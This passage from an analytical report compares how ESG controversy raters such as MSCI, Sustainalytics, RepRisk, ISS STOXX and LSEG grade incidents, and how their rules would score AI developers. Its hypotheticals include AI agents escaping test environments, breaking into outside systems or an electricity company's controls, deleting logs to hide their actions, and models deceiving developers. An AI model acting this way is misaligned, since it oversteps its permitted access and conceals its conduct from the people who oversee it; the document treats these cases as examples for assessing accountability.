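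MSCI grades the health effects of a product by the risk it poses as well as the injuries it has caused. A product is rated Very Serious if it is a leading cause of death or permanent disability, Serious if it poses "significant health risks", Medium if the risks are noticeable, and Minimal if they are mild or possible.

MSCI describes its criteria as representative rather than comprehensive, and they allow two ways to grade the hypothetical case of the user who was hospitalized after following a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. An analyst could grade the user's injury. The scale would be Low because only one person was hurt, so the case would be Moderate, with a score of 4, if the injury was debilitating, or Minor, with a score of 6, if the user recovered quickly. Or the analyst could decide that the chatbot poses significant health risks to the thousands of people who ask it medical questions,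 which would make the case Severe, with a score of 1.

Grading the product seems better when there is evidence that the chatbot gives many users the same bad advice, since a flaw in a model affects everyone who uses it. Without such evidence, the analyst would be grading one family's lawsuit as if many people had been harmed.

MSCI's grade does not depend on the age of the people harmed. Its list of vulnerable groups covers Indigenous communities, groups identified by United Nations human rights investigations, and people from countries in international armed conflicts. Children count only if they belong to one of these groups. A chatbot that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves would therefore get the same grade as one that encouraged adults to do so. A rater of AI developers should probably change this rule, because many of a chatbot's users may be minors and the developer can take steps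 to find out which ones are.

### How Sustainalytics, RepRisk and ISS STOXX grade severity

Until September 2025, Sustainalytics scored each incident from 1 to 10 for its impact and again for the risk to the company's reputation. According to Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Controversy Ratings* (2024), analysts judging impact considered the depth, breadth and duration of the harm, how accountable the company was, and how exceptional the incident was in its industry. They based reputational risk partly on "notoriety", meaning how often the media had covered the incident, the reach of those outlets and the tone of their coverage.

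An analyst then reviewed all of a company's incidents on one topic and gave the event a category from 1 to 5, and could override the incident scores. Category 5 typically meant egregious behavior, frequent recurrence and an unwillingness to address the risks. Category 4 meant systemic or structural problems and a weak response. Category 2 meant few recurrences and adequate or strong management systems or company response. Good management systems could therefore soften the grade of a bad event. This is a problem if the incident record is meant to check the policy score, because a developer with an impressive safety framework could get a milder grade than a rival for the same failure.

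Morningstar Sustainalytics' *ESG Controversies Research Methodology Update* (2025) announced that impact would be graded separately from financial risk. The impact grade now depends on four factors: how serious the harm is (scale), how large or widespread it is (scope), what anyone has done to reverse or compensate for it (remediation), and how much of it is attributable to the company (role). The risk grade estimates how much of the company's value the event could destroy, adjusted for the company's financial health. Media coverage is no longer a separate factor in the impact grade, although damage to reputation can still raise the risk grade.

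Some of the older approach may still be in use, since Sustainalytics tells companies that its analysts look for information on exceptionality and reputational impact. It describes the categories in words such as "moderate", "significant" and "high", without numerical thresholds like MSCI's. An outsider can therefore reproduce many of MSCI's grades from a news report but would have to guess at Sustainalytics's grades.

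RepRisk grades severity as low, medium or high, based on the consequences, the number of people affected, and whether the harm was accidental, negligent, intentional or systematic. The firm separately records the reach of the source and whether the issue is new for the company in that location.

The cause of an AI incident is useful to grade. An agent might leave its test environment because an engineer configured a network badly, or because managers knew it tended to do so and ran it anyway. The damage could be identical, but the managers' decision is much stronger evidence of how the company behaves. MSCI considers deliberate action only when a company obstructs, conceals or retaliates. RepRisk's categories still need adapting, because an agent can carry out a plan that no person intended. The rater should grade what the developer knew and did, and ignore the agent's apparent intentions.

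Novelty is less useful for grading conduct. RepRisk gives more weight to new exposure, which makes sense for a measure of reputation because a scandal surprises people less the second time. But a developer whose agents escape for the third time has already had two warnings, so ISS STOXX's practice of counting recurrence as a factor in severity suits conduct better. ISS STOXX's analysts also consider whether the harm is reversible, whether the practice continues and whether it reflects company policy.

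ISS STOXX uses four levels of severity. A case is Very severe if the company caused or contributed to a critical impact, and Severe if it caused or contributed to a significant one. Moderate covers lesser impacts and grave ones to which the company is only linked. Potential covers cases where the impact or the company's involvement is unclear. Two other indicators track verification and remediation. The remediation indicator ranges from no announced measures to credible measures that an outsider has usually confirmed. The overall score runs from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst.

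Under these indicators, a very severe failure scores 8, an amber signal, while it is only a credible allegation. An admission counts as verification, so a developer that admits the failure and does nothing more moves to 10, the only score with a red signal. A developer that admits it and begins a relevant action plan moves to 7. Admitting the failure therefore improves the score only if the developer also acts, which seems right. But a developer that stays silent can remain at 8 until someone else proves the allegation.

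S&P Global's *What is the Controversies Screening Dataset?* describes a method that separates an incident's impact from the company's response more clearly. Analysts rate the impact as Severe, Major, Medium or Minor and give the response its own rating. This suits AI incidents, because how bad an event was and how well the developer handled it are both worth knowing, and readers can't tell either from a single combined rating.

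### Role when the product is a model

A company's role in an incident matters a great deal for AI developers, because customers and strangers do so much with their products. In MSCI's table, an Indirect role improves the score by only one point. But in ongoing cases, that point changes the flag's color at every severity except Minor, from red to orange, orange to yellow, or yellow to green.

Suppose a gang uses a model to write messages that trick 3,000 people out of their savings. If the losses impair the victims' livelihoods without destroying them, the harm is Serious. The scale is Extremely Widespread, so the case is Severe. The developer's role is Indirect because the gang misused the product, so the score is 2, a yellow flag. If the developer's own agent had emptied the accounts while carrying out a task, the score would be 1, an orange flag.

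MSCI bases a company's role in an incident on how much control the company may have over preventing or limiting the harm. By that principle, a developer's role should vary between cases of misuse. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps some control because it can watch for fraud and close accounts. Publishing the model's weights leaves a developer with little control afterward, but the developer chose to give that control up. Under its rule, MSCI would usually classify both developers as Indirect, along with a company whose model was very hard to misuse and one that had ignored months of warnings.

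MSCI also treats a company's role as Indirect while the role is still uncertain and under investigation. Engineers can take months to work out why an AI agent did something, so the developer might keep this milder classification for most of the time the incident is in the news. MSCI can change the classification later, but investors may have made their decisions by then.

ISS STOXX gives no such discount, because a supplier that contributes to the harm can receive any grade up to Very severe. This rule could be too strict if it held a developer fully responsible for every crime in which someone used a chatbot to write a letter. The rater has to check for a clearly defined link between the product and the harm, which ISS STOXX does as part of assessing credibility. For AI, the rater could sensibly test that link by considering how much harder the crime would have been without the model and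 whether the developer had reasonable means to stop it.

When an autonomous AI agent exceeds a customer's instructions, the developer's role should be graded as Direct. MSCI gives that grade to a manufacturer in its example of patients suing over malfunctioning pacemakers, and such an agent is more like a faulty pacemaker than a misused tool. The developer's role would be harder to grade if the customer's instructions were reckless.

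### Comparison with other companies

Under its older method, Sustainalytics checked whether other companies in the country or sector had been in similar incidents and, if so, whether anything made this case stand out. This is of some use to investors, because if every mining company in a region has the same dispute over water, the dispute will not help an investor choose among them.

Exceptionality is a weak measure of conduct, especially in an industry with a handful of leading companies. If agents from three developers broke into outside systems in the same year, a fourth break-in would match the industry pattern and could get a lower grade than the first, even though the people whose systems the agents entered would be no better off. Developers would also have less reason to improve, since each could count on the others' failures to make its own look normal.

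Some of MSCI's criteria have the opposite effect. When many companies contribute to a problem, MSCI can grade the scale by each company's share of it. The scale is Extremely Widespread for a company among the top three contributors by sales or production, and Extensive for a company that is one of many. Applied to AI, this rule would hold the largest developers most responsible for harms that the whole industry causes. It seems fairer than exceptionality, although a careful developer could get a worse grade because its product is popular.

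### Near misses

The hypothetical AI agent that breaks into another company's system without doing damage shows how MSCI's method treats near misses. The harm is Minimal and the scale is Low, so the case is Minor. Even with a Direct role and Ongoing status, the case scores 6, which is a green flag.

A more alarming case is scored almost the same way. Suppose the agent gains control of the switches at an electricity company that supplies a million people, then stops. If the analyst counts the people who lost power, there are none, and the score is still 6. If the analyst instead counts the people in danger, the scale becomes Extremely Widespread. But Minimal harm cannot be rated worse than Moderate before adjustment, so the score is 4, the same as for the plant explosion that killed six workers.

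Under MSCI's rule, a case could become Severe if "the company, its representatives or employees" try to hide what happened. An AI agent that deletes the log of its own actions is probably none of these. If the developer finds the deletion and reports it, there is no reason to treat the company as dishonest. But an agent that conceals its actions is far more worrying than one that doesn't, and MSCI's scale has no way to record that difference.

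Other parts of the method can produce odd comparisons. MSCI may grade the scale of a governance case by who criticizes the company, and criticism from two influential outside groups or one government agency counts as Extensive. If two such groups condemned a developer for releasing a model without its promised safety report, the case would be Moderate and score 4, worse than the break-in. An analyst could also open a governance case about the break-in, but its score would then depend on whether such groups or an agency had criticized the company.

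ISS STOXX makes more allowance for harm that has not happened, because its definition of severity covers potential as well as actual impact. The grade depends on the subject. A confirmed delivery of military supplies can be graded Severe before anyone is hurt, if ISS STOXX expects the equipment's use to violate human rights law with critical consequences. An isolated case of deforestation with only prospective effects is graded Potential. A rater of AI developers could learn from the military example, which depends on a confirmed act, a likely use and a grave consequence.

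Sustainalytics's financial grade could reflect a near miss if the event threatened a developer's contracts or led a regulator to halt a product. RepRisk would probably give the break-in low or medium severity, depending on how it judged the cause. But the break-in's novelty and the reach of the newspapers that covered it could affect the company's RepRisk Index.

There are good reasons to grade only harm that has happened. Other people can check how many died or lost money, and a court can test the evidence. Potential harm can't be checked this way, particularly in AI, where a critic can describe almost any failure as a step toward catastrophe. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, so a grade for potential harm could reflect the grader's general views more than the company's conduct. Outsiders also often learn of a near miss only because the developer disclosed it, and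 a harsh grade would discourage other developers from disclosing theirs.

Luck often determines how much damage an incident does. Two developers could make the same mistake with the same kind of agent, and one agent might enter an empty test server while the other enters a hospital's network. A record of realized harm would make the developers' conduct look very different. It would also contain little information about the worst risks until one of them materialized. Aviva Investors makes a similar complaint about controversy scores in general. It compares them to the steam vents on a volcano and warns that investors who watch only the vents may miss the magma building under companies with clean reputations.

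The answer depends on whether graders can estimate potential harm with reasonable consistency. They are more likely to do so if they keep to the facts of the incident. A grader could ask what would probably have happened if the agent had continued with the access it already had, or if one more safeguard had failed. The relevant facts are what the agent could reach, what stopped it and whether the developer noticed. For example, the potential harm was serious if the agent could have altered patients' records and stopped only because its task ended, but much less serious if a working access control blocked it from the records.

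A rater could publish separate grades for actual and potential harm. Readers who distrust the grade for potential harm could still use the one for actual harm, which can be verified. The rater would also avoid treating a frightening event with no victims as equivalent to one that killed several people. MSCI already does part of this in its product safety criteria, which allow a dangerous product to get a high severity grade because of the risk it poses. To reduce the incentive for secrecy, the rater could credit companies for prompt disclosure in a separate grade for their response, as S&P Global's design would allow.

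### Severity scales for AI incidents

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, has definitions that come close to this two-part scale. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) separates actual harm from potential harm and gives each its own levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI incident | An AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
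| Serious AI incident | The event leads to a death or to a serious form of one of those harms |
| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope |
| AI hazard | The event could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Serious AI hazard | The event could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

On this scale, the break-in at the electricity company would be a serious hazard, one level above the first break-in, while MSCI's rules could give both the same score. The OECD's levels are broad, though, so one death and 500 deaths could both be serious incidents, and graders may disagree about what is plausible. The OECD wanted to avoid being too prescriptive, which is reasonable for a definition that many governments have to share. Someone rating companies would need finer steps, and could use MSCI's head counts for actual harm and the OECD's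 hazard levels for potential harm.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an event and its effects on people and the planet. Reporting these facts may improve the consistency of grades more than better definitions would, because graders cannot agree on how many people were in danger if the report omits what the system controlled. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) finds that existing databases lack detail and a standard structure, and proposes additions including a severity field.

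Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a scheme for coding entries in the AI Incident Database. It distinguishes events that caused tangible harm, events that created an imminent risk of it (which it calls near misses), and events where the risk was real but not imminent. Imminence is a helpful addition to the OECD's levels because an agent already inside a control system poses a more immediate risk than a flaw that an attacker might someday exploit.

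The legal definitions are less useful as scales, because they mostly determine whether a developer must report an incident. The EU's code of practice does set different deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. But these reflect how soon the authorities may need to act, and using them to rank severity would place a serious cybersecurity breach above a death. California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for most incidents, but its rule on models that deceive their developers covers one kind of near miss.

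The language model behind MIT's AI Incident Tracker can grade many reports by the same instructions. This consistency is valuable but does not make the grades correct. If the model tends to underrate intrusions because the reports mention no victims, it will underrate nearly all of them.

Human graders can disagree about how severe a case is, and there is little public evidence on how often they do. The methodology documents of MSCI, Sustainalytics and ISS STOXX give no figures for how often two analysts, working separately, assign the same case the same severity. Sustainalytics and ISS STOXX each send their most severe grades to a committee, which can correct individual errors but may also hide how often analysts disagree.

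Occasional disagreements over grades matter little when a rater covers thousands of companies, but a single disputed case could change the ranking of a dozen AI developers, especially on a scale like MSCI's, where moving from Moderate to Severe lowers the score by three points. A rater with that small a group will have few enough cases to have two people grade each one independently and to publish both grades when they differ. It could also give its graders several versions of the same incident, varying the number of victims or the safeguard in place, to find out which details change their grades.

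## Combining the incident record with the policy score

After grading a company's incidents, a rater has to decide how much they should change the overall rating. Some raters publish the incident record as a separate score. Others average it with the policy score, or lower the policy score by subtracting points or multiplying by a fraction. A rater can also use an *override*, in which one grave incident determines the result regardless of the company's policies.

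The choice of rule matters most when a company's policies are much better or worse than its conduct. To compare the rules, suppose two AI developers have the same grave incident. Developer A has a detailed safety framework and a policy score of 80 out of 100, while Developer B has a vague framework and a score of 40.

### Keeping the scores separate

MSCI Controversies, the product that contains MSCI's case scores and colored flags, leaves the policy score out. A company gets the score of its worst case:

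> company score = lowest score among its cases, or 10 if it has none

In MSCI's example, a company with one red-flag child labor case, two yellow-flag workplace safety cases, and no environmental or governance cases gets a red flag overall.

If the incident at Developers A and B is Very Severe, Direct and Ongoing, both score 0 and get a red flag, which good policies cannot remove. For example, if a company is sued over unequal pay for women, MSCI may close its case if a court dismisses the allegations, but a company-wide diversity policy would make no difference. Readers see the policy score and the flag side by side and can decide which matters more.

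This rule is weak because it counts only the worst case. A developer with ten Moderate cases scores 4, the same as a developer with one, if all of them are direct and ongoing. MSCI used to lower a company's score for a pattern of cases but dropped that rule in October 2025. A second grave incident also doesn't lower the score of a developer that already has a red flag, because that score is already 0.

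Repeated incidents can still count if an analyst groups them into one case. Suppose three similar accidents at a developer's data-center construction sites each leave nine workers with debilitating injuries. As separate cases, each is Moderate and the company scores 4. If the analyst treats them as one case with 27 victims, the case is Severe and the company scores 1. The score therefore depends more on how the analyst groups the accidents than on whether the company had one or three.

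### How cases enter the MSCI ESG rating

MSCI also subtracts points for controversies in its main ESG rating. For each environmental or social issue, it gives the company a management score from 0 to 10, based on its practices and performance, and then applies a deduction. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) sets out these amounts:

| Severity of the case | Points lost if the case is not structural | Points lost if it is structural |
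|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0 | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Severe | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Very Severe | 3 | 5 |

A case is structural if analysts think it reveals problems in the company's risk management that could have material consequences later. Analysts can also ask a committee to exclude a case if the company has dealt with it and a repeat seems unlikely to pose a material risk.

A Very Severe structural case would lower Developer A's management score on the affected issue from 8 to 3, and Developer B's from 4 to 0, the bottom of the scale. The effect on the final letter grade is much smaller. MSCI calculates the score for each issue by subtracting the gap between risk exposure and management from 7, so a deduction from the management score normally lowers the issue score by the same amount. But the issue is one part of a weighted average in which governance alone counts for at least 33%.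 If the issue has a weight of 20%, the largest possible deduction lowers the average by 1 point out of 10. Each letter grade covers about 1.4 points, so the company could keep its grade, depending on where it started and how MSCI adjusts the average for its industry.

The 2024 version applied until March 23, 2026. Its replacement still subtracts points for controversies from the management score. In an example from MSCI (2026), a company scores 9.0 for its practices, loses 1.3 for controversies and ends with 7.7. MSCI announced in October 2025 that indirect and concluded controversies would count for less in the new version. This change helps AI developers whose customers misuse their models, because MSCI usually classifies the developer's role in such cases as Indirect.

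The new version also has a 0.1-point buffer around each letter threshold, which prevents ratings from changing back and forth. A Moderate, non-structural case on an issue with a 10% weight lowers the average by 0.08 points. Unless the industry adjustment enlarges that drop, the case might not change a company's letter rating, even if the company was right at the threshold.

### Averaging

LSEG (2026) uses an average in its older model, the D&A ESG Scores. Both the policy score and the controversy score run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The combined score follows this rule:

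> If the controversy score is lower than the policy score: combined score = (policy score + controversy score) ÷ 2
>
> Otherwise: combined score = policy score

Suppose the incident gives both developers a controversy score of 45. Developer A falls from 80 to 62.5, while Developer B stays at 40 because its controversy score is higher than its policy score. The same thing happens in LSEG's example of two water companies with one controversy each. One company has a policy score of 64 and a controversy score of 25, and falls to 44. The other has a policy score of 42 and a controversy score of 75, and stays at 42.

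LSEG's condition prevents a high controversy score from raising a company's overall score above its policy score. A company with no controversies gets a controversy score of 100, so with a simple average, a policy score of 40 would become an overall score of 70. Even Developer B's score would rise to 42.5 after a grave incident. However, the condition also means that a company with weak policies can have several incidents before its rating changes.

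The rule also weakens the reward for better policies after an incident. If Developer B raised its policy score from 40 to 60, its combined score would rise only to 52.5. The smaller reward might discourage it from writing a better safety framework, although a developer with an incident probably needs one most.

Good policies can also make up for very bad conduct under this rule. Even with the worst possible record, Developer A would score 40, half its policy score, and tie with a developer that had a policy score of 40 and no incidents.

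The controversy score also does not reflect how serious an incident was. LSEG counts a company's media controversies on 23 topics and compares the count with those of other companies in the industry. Its "severity weights" depend on the company's market value. A death caused by a chatbot and a complaint about its subscription fee could each count as one controversy.

### Deductions

LSEG's newer model replaces the average with a deduction. LSEG (2026) calls the result the ESG Score Plus. Its scores run from 0 to 5, and for controversies 5 is the worst. Leaving aside an adjustment for the countries where a company operates, the version that covers risk works like this:

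> Plus score = policy score − (*f* × 0.476 × controversy score)

The factor *f* is smaller than 1 for companies whose policy score is below 2.343, the median in a sample that LSEG used to design the model. Companies above the median receive the full deduction.

On this scale, Developer A's policy score of 80 becomes 4.0 and Developer B's score of 40 becomes 2.0. The controversy score of 45 from the older model cannot be used here, because the two models calculate it differently and their scales run in opposite directions. Suppose each developer has a controversy score of 3. Developer A loses 1.43 points and ends with 2.57, or about 51 out of 100. Developer B would end with 0.57, or about 11 out of 100, if it took the full deduction. But it is below the median, so it loses less and ends between 11 and 40; LSEG gives the exact factor only in a chart.

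LSEG argues that controversies add less information about a company that already scores poorly. That is reasonable for describing how companies differ overall, but it makes less sense for holding them to account, because Developer B caused the same harm as Developer A.

The new model counts repeated incidents, but each additional one adds less. For each type of controversy, it uses this formula, up to a maximum of 5:

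> category score = 5 × log(1 + *n*) ÷ log(1 + *κ*)

Here *n* is the number of events, with older ones counting for less, and *κ* (kappa) is the value of *n* at which the score reaches its maximum. For public health, *κ* is about 3.4, so one new event gives a category score of 2.3, two give 3.7, three give 4.7, and four reach the maximum of 5. LSEG sets *κ* lower for types of controversy that the press rarely reports. One new child labor event therefore scores 4.5, while one new event involving anticompetitive behavior scores 1.2.

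LSEG then averages the scores for ten categories with equal weight. A company with the maximum score in one category and no events in the others averages 0.5 out of 5. That would lower its score by 0.24 points before a further adjustment for company size. This is a problem for rating AI developers, because a company could have many incidents of one kind, such as agents breaking into outside systems, and a good record on everything else.

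Some AI incidents might not count. The new model's ten categories come from international standards for business conduct and leave out several topics from the older model, including privacy, customer health and safety, and responsible research. The older model defines public health controversies as those that harm people who are neither employees nor customers. If the new model uses the same definition, a lawsuit by a user hospitalized after following a chatbot's advice would not lower the developer's score.

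A company can also offset controversies with credit for something unrelated. The fullest version of the Plus score adds 0.4 times a score for green revenue, meaning income from environmentally beneficial products. A company that earned all its revenue from such products would gain 2 points, enough to cancel a controversy score of 4.2. A rating of AI developers would have the same flaw if bonus points for safety research could cancel a deduction for harming users.

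LSEG uses a stricter rule for missing policies than for some kinds of misconduct. A company that doesn't assess its operations for corruption risk cannot score above 3 on conduct and corruption. A company fined for corruption loses only one of the indicators in that theme and faces no such limit, although the controversy deduction may separately lower its Plus score.

### Proportional cuts

Morningstar Sustainalytics reduces a company's management score by a percentage:

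> adjusted management score = management score × (1 − cut)

Sustainalytics says it cuts a company's management score by 25% for a Category 3 event, 25–50% for Category 4, and 50% or more for Category 5. It applies the cut to the score for the issue concerned when it researches the company in full, and to the overall management score when it uses its simpler Core framework.

If the developers' policy scores were management scores, a Category 4 event would lower Developer A's score from 80 to between 40 and 60, and Developer B's from 40 to between 20 and 30. Because both would lose the same share of their score, Developer A would lose twice as many points as Developer B, and a developer with a score of 0 would lose no points for any event.

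Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Rating Methodology Update* (2025) announced that from September 2025 minor events (Categories 1 and 2) would no longer affect the main rating, though they would still appear in the report. Several minor incidents on the same topic might together justify a higher category, but if they are spread across topics, they may never reach Category 3.

The same update limited the ESG Risk Rating to an event's financial risk. This is a large change for wealthy AI developers. An event with a high impact on the public but little financial effect gets Category 4 in the separate controversy rating. In the ESG Risk Rating, it would be only Category 2 and would not lower the score. An investor who buys only the ESG Risk Rating could miss an incident that seriously harmed other people.

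S&P Global's Media and Stakeholder Analysis also uses a multiplier, which lowers a company's scores on the topics an incident affects. With an illustrative multiplier of 0.7, Developer A's score would fall from 80 to 56 and Developer B's from 40 to 28. A rater can also account for repeated incidents by applying a separate multiplier for each. Three smaller incidents with a multiplier of 0.9 each would reduce a score of 80 to about 58.

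### Overrides and exclusions

Under an override, a sufficiently serious incident determines the result regardless of the policy score. MSCI's Global Norms screens work this way. They use controversy flags to identify companies that may have departed from international standards, including the UN Global Compact, the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and the conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO). A company with one red flag on a relevant topic is rated Fail, and a company with one orange flag goes on the Watch List. Developers A and B would both fail if the incident received a red flag.

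The result depends heavily on how MSCI classifies the case. Privacy and product safety fall only under the OECD screen, so a developer whose chatbot did very severe harm to customers would fail that screen and pass the others. If MSCI classified the same event as a human rights case, the developer would also fail the screens for the UN Global Compact and the UN's principles on business and human rights. Many investors use only one of these screens, so two investors could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer.

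The company's role matters just as much. A red flag requires direct involvement, so a developer cannot fail because other people misused its model, however many people died as a result. The worst such case gets an orange flag and puts the developer on the Watch List. A directly involved developer can also move from Fail to the Watch List by partly resolving the case. This gives it a reason to start fixing the problem, but a reader who sees only the new label might think the incident was less serious than it was.

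Indexes often use similar rules. MSCI's ESG Leaders indexes, for example, have required a controversy score of at least 3 from new members and at least 1 from existing ones. Exclusion can lead index funds to sell a company's shares, which makes it a stronger penalty than a lower letter grade. Privately held developers are not in these indexes, so they do not face this penalty.

A rater could also use an override to cap the overall score. A cap of 50 would lower Developer A from 80 to 50 and leave Developer B at 40. A cap of 30 would lower both to 30. To affect companies with weak policies, the cap has to be below their scores.

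### Comparing the rules

The table shows both developers' results out of 100. The rules measure incidents differently, so the assumptions about the incident are not exactly equivalent across rules. For the proportional cuts and the MSCI deduction, the table treats the policy score as the management score on the affected issue.

| Rule | Assumption about the incident | Developer A (policy score 80) | Developer B (policy score 40) |
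|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score | Red flag | 80, with a red flag | 40, with a red flag |
| Deduction in MSCI's 2024 rating | Very Severe and structural | 30 | 0 |
| LSEG's older average | Controversy score of 45 out of 100 | 62.5 | 40 |
| LSEG's newer deduction | Controversy score of 3 out of 5 | 51 | Between 11 and 40 |
| Sustainalytics' cut | Category 4 | 40–60 | 20–30 |
| Sustainalytics' cut | Category 5 | 40 or less | 20 or less |
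| Multiplier | 0.7 | 56 | 28 |
| Global Norms override | Red flag on a covered topic | Fail | Fail |

LSEG's older average is the most lenient toward companies with weak policies, because Developer B loses nothing. LSEG's newer deduction also favors them, but less. Proportional cuts take fewer points from a company with weak policies than from one with strong policies, although they take the same share of each score. MSCI's deduction takes the same number of points from both companies until the weaker one's score reaches 0.

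MSCI's company score and the Global Norms screens are based on the worst case, so they ignore repeated smaller incidents. Sustainalytics' main rating also ignores them if they stay in Categories 1 and 2. Both LSEG models count them, but neither gives more weight to more serious harm. In LSEG's older model, a developer with five consumer complaints could get a worse controversy score than a developer with one fatal accident.

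Comparing Developer A with a third developer, which has a policy score of 40 and no incidents, shows how far good policies can make up for bad conduct. Under LSEG's older average, Developer A never scores below the third developer. Under the newer deduction, Developer A can lose up to 2.38 points on a 5-point scale, which would put it below the third developer at about 32 out of 100. A Category 5 cut of 50% brings Developer A level with the third developer, and a larger cut puts it behind. Under the Global Norms rule, Developer A fails and the third developer passes.

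Overrides are the best protection against a company that writes good policies and ignores them, but they make the rating depend on one judgment about one case. That is a serious drawback when the case is still only an allegation. A deduction limits the damage from a mistaken judgment, because if analysts grade a case one level too high, the score changes by only a few points.

### Percentile ranking in a small group

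LSEG's older model has another problem for a rating that covers only frontier AI developers. It turns the number of controversies into a percentile, which shows how a company's record compares with the records of others in its industry. LSEG applies this formula only to companies that have controversies:

> controversy score = 100 × (number of companies with more controversies + half the number with the same count, including the company itself) ÷ number of companies with controversies

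The actual calculation first adjusts the counts for company size, but every company in this example is in the same size class, so the adjustment makes no difference.

Suppose seven developers have 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 9 controversies, and Developer A is one of the four with 4. Two developers have more, and half of the four tied developers is two, so Developer A's score is 100 × (2 + 2) ÷ 7, or 57. Small changes can move that score a long way:

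| What changes | Developer A's new controversy score |
|---|---|
| Developer A has one more controversy | 29 |
| The three developers tied with it each have one fewer | 36 |
| The developer with nine leaves the group | 50 |
| Every developer has twice as many controversies | 57 |

One more controversy halves Developer A's controversy score and lowers its combined score from about 69 to 54, which takes it from B+ to B– on LSEG's letter scale. Developer A can lose almost as many points when its rivals improve, even if its own conduct stays the same. But if every developer's conduct becomes twice as bad, the scores don't change.

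The developer with nine controversies scores 7 and would still score 7 with 30, so the ranking gives it no incentive to avoid more. Moving one place changes a score by about 14 points in this group of seven, compared with about 0.14 points in a group of 700 companies with different counts.

The results are even less stable when few developers have controversies. If only one has any, it scores 50, whether it had a single minor incident or 20 grave ones. If a second developer then has an incident, the first one's score will rise to 75, stay at 50 or fall to 25, depending on which has more.

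In practice, LSEG would compare a listed AI developer with a larger industry group, such as software and IT services. That would make the ranking more stable, but most companies in the group do not train frontier models and could not have the same kinds of incident.

Ranking can have consequences in large groups too. In 2022 S&P Dow Jones Indices removed Tesla from the S&P 500 ESG Index because other companies in its industry group had improved and Tesla had fallen into the bottom quarter. S&P's media analysis had picked up claims of racial discrimination at a Tesla factory and the company's handling of an investigation into crashes involving its driver-assistance system, but Tesla's overall score had stayed about the same since the previous year.

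The argument for ranking is that nobody knows how many controversies are acceptable for a given kind of company. LSEG says it "does not presume to define what 'good' looks like" and uses the data to determine relative performance. This argument is more convincing for water companies, which are numerous and long established, than for frontier AI developers. One of the seven developers would rank first even if all of them had dangerous practices.

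Other raters use fixed standards for incidents. Clarity AI, a sustainability data company, compares most numerical indicators, such as carbon emissions, with those of industry peers, but it assesses a company's policies and controversies without comparing them with peers'. MSCI also scores cases against fixed criteria, so a developer's red flag does not depend on what its rivals did.

### How ratings of AI developers count incidents

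The main ratings of AI developers do not use a fixed rule for combining incidents with policies. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closest to combining them. Experts use their judgment to grade each developer, considering the incident indicator along with the other evidence rather than subtracting a set number of points for incidents.

The incident indicator would probably have little effect on the final grade. It is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so it would determine about 2% of the overall grade if indicators and domains were weighted equally. The experts can give it more weight, so a grave incident could lower the whole current harms domain to an F. Even then, a developer with a C in the other five domains would fall only to about a C– overall if the domains counted equally.

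Experts might also count the incident in other domains. A break-in by an AI agent could be evidence of poor risk assessment or weak governance, as well as current harm. This could bring the penalty closer to what the incident deserves, but readers would not know how many times the experts had counted it.

Expert judgment has advantages for grading AI incidents. Experts can recognize that a near miss was serious, and they don't have to fit a new kind of event into categories designed for factories and banks. They can also discount a story that technical evidence contradicts. With only a few developers to grade, they have time to read about each incident in detail.

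SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks are based only on the text, so incidents don't affect them. Developers A and B would keep their scores of 80 and 40 after any incident. A developer might even improve its score by responding to an incident with a more detailed framework, before anyone could tell whether it was following the new commitments.

The study of voluntary commitments to the White House scores what companies disclose about their behavior. An incident would probably affect a company's score only if it changed the public evidence on one of those commitments. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades openness, so a developer might earn credit for publishing information about an incident but would not lose points for the harm itself. AI Lab Watch grades safety practices, and an incident can be evidence that a practice is weak.

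These approaches make it hard to predict how much misconduct will lower a rating. A company that LSEG rates can calculate roughly how much another controversy would lower its score, but an AI developer cannot do the same with the AI Safety Index because its grade depends on how seven experts would read the evidence. That uncertainty makes the grade harder to manipulate, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the experts treated two developers the same way for similar incidents.

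## How long a past incident counts

The effect of an incident on a rating also depends on its age. Raters use a *lapse rule* to decide when a past incident weighs less or stops counting. A calendar rule closes a case after a set period, while an evidence rule closes it only when the company has repaired the damage or shown that the allegation was wrong. A calendar rule is easy to apply and predict, but a company can benefit from it just by waiting. An evidence rule gives the company a reason to act, but somebody has to check the repair.

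### How MSCI closes a case

MSCI may change a case's status if a court, outside investigation or independent audit rejects the allegation, if the accusers withdraw it, if the company takes steps to resolve it, or if public attention fades.

The hypothetical explosion that killed six workers at a chemical plant is a Moderate case, which scores 4 while it is Ongoing. If the company has set aside money for the families but hasn't paid it out, the case stays Ongoing. Once the company has agreed on a compensation plan and brought its safety equipment up to international standards, MSCI can call the case Partially Concluded, even if some health claims are still under investigation, and the score rises to 5. When the company has settled every claim and the criticism has stopped, the case is Concluded and scores 6.

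The company can also reach 6 without taking any action. If nobody is criticizing or suing it, MSCI may conclude a Moderate case one year after the last public criticism, a Severe case after two years and a Very Severe case after three, "regardless of any additional actions taken by the company". One year after concluding a case, MSCI archives it and removes it from the company's profile. Minor cases go straight to the archive one year after they open if no new criticism or updates appear.

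A company that compensated most of the families but still faces criticism therefore scores 5, while one that paid nothing but is no longer criticized scores 6. This fits MSCI's aim of identifying reputational risk, because a forgotten accident does little harm to a company's reputation. As a measure of conduct, though, the scores rank the two companies in the wrong order.

MSCI's criteria would treat an AI agent's harmless break-in as Minor. Under the rule for Minor cases, a case that opened in October 2026 could disappear in October 2027, even if the developer had not found out why its agent broke in.

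### One case under different rules

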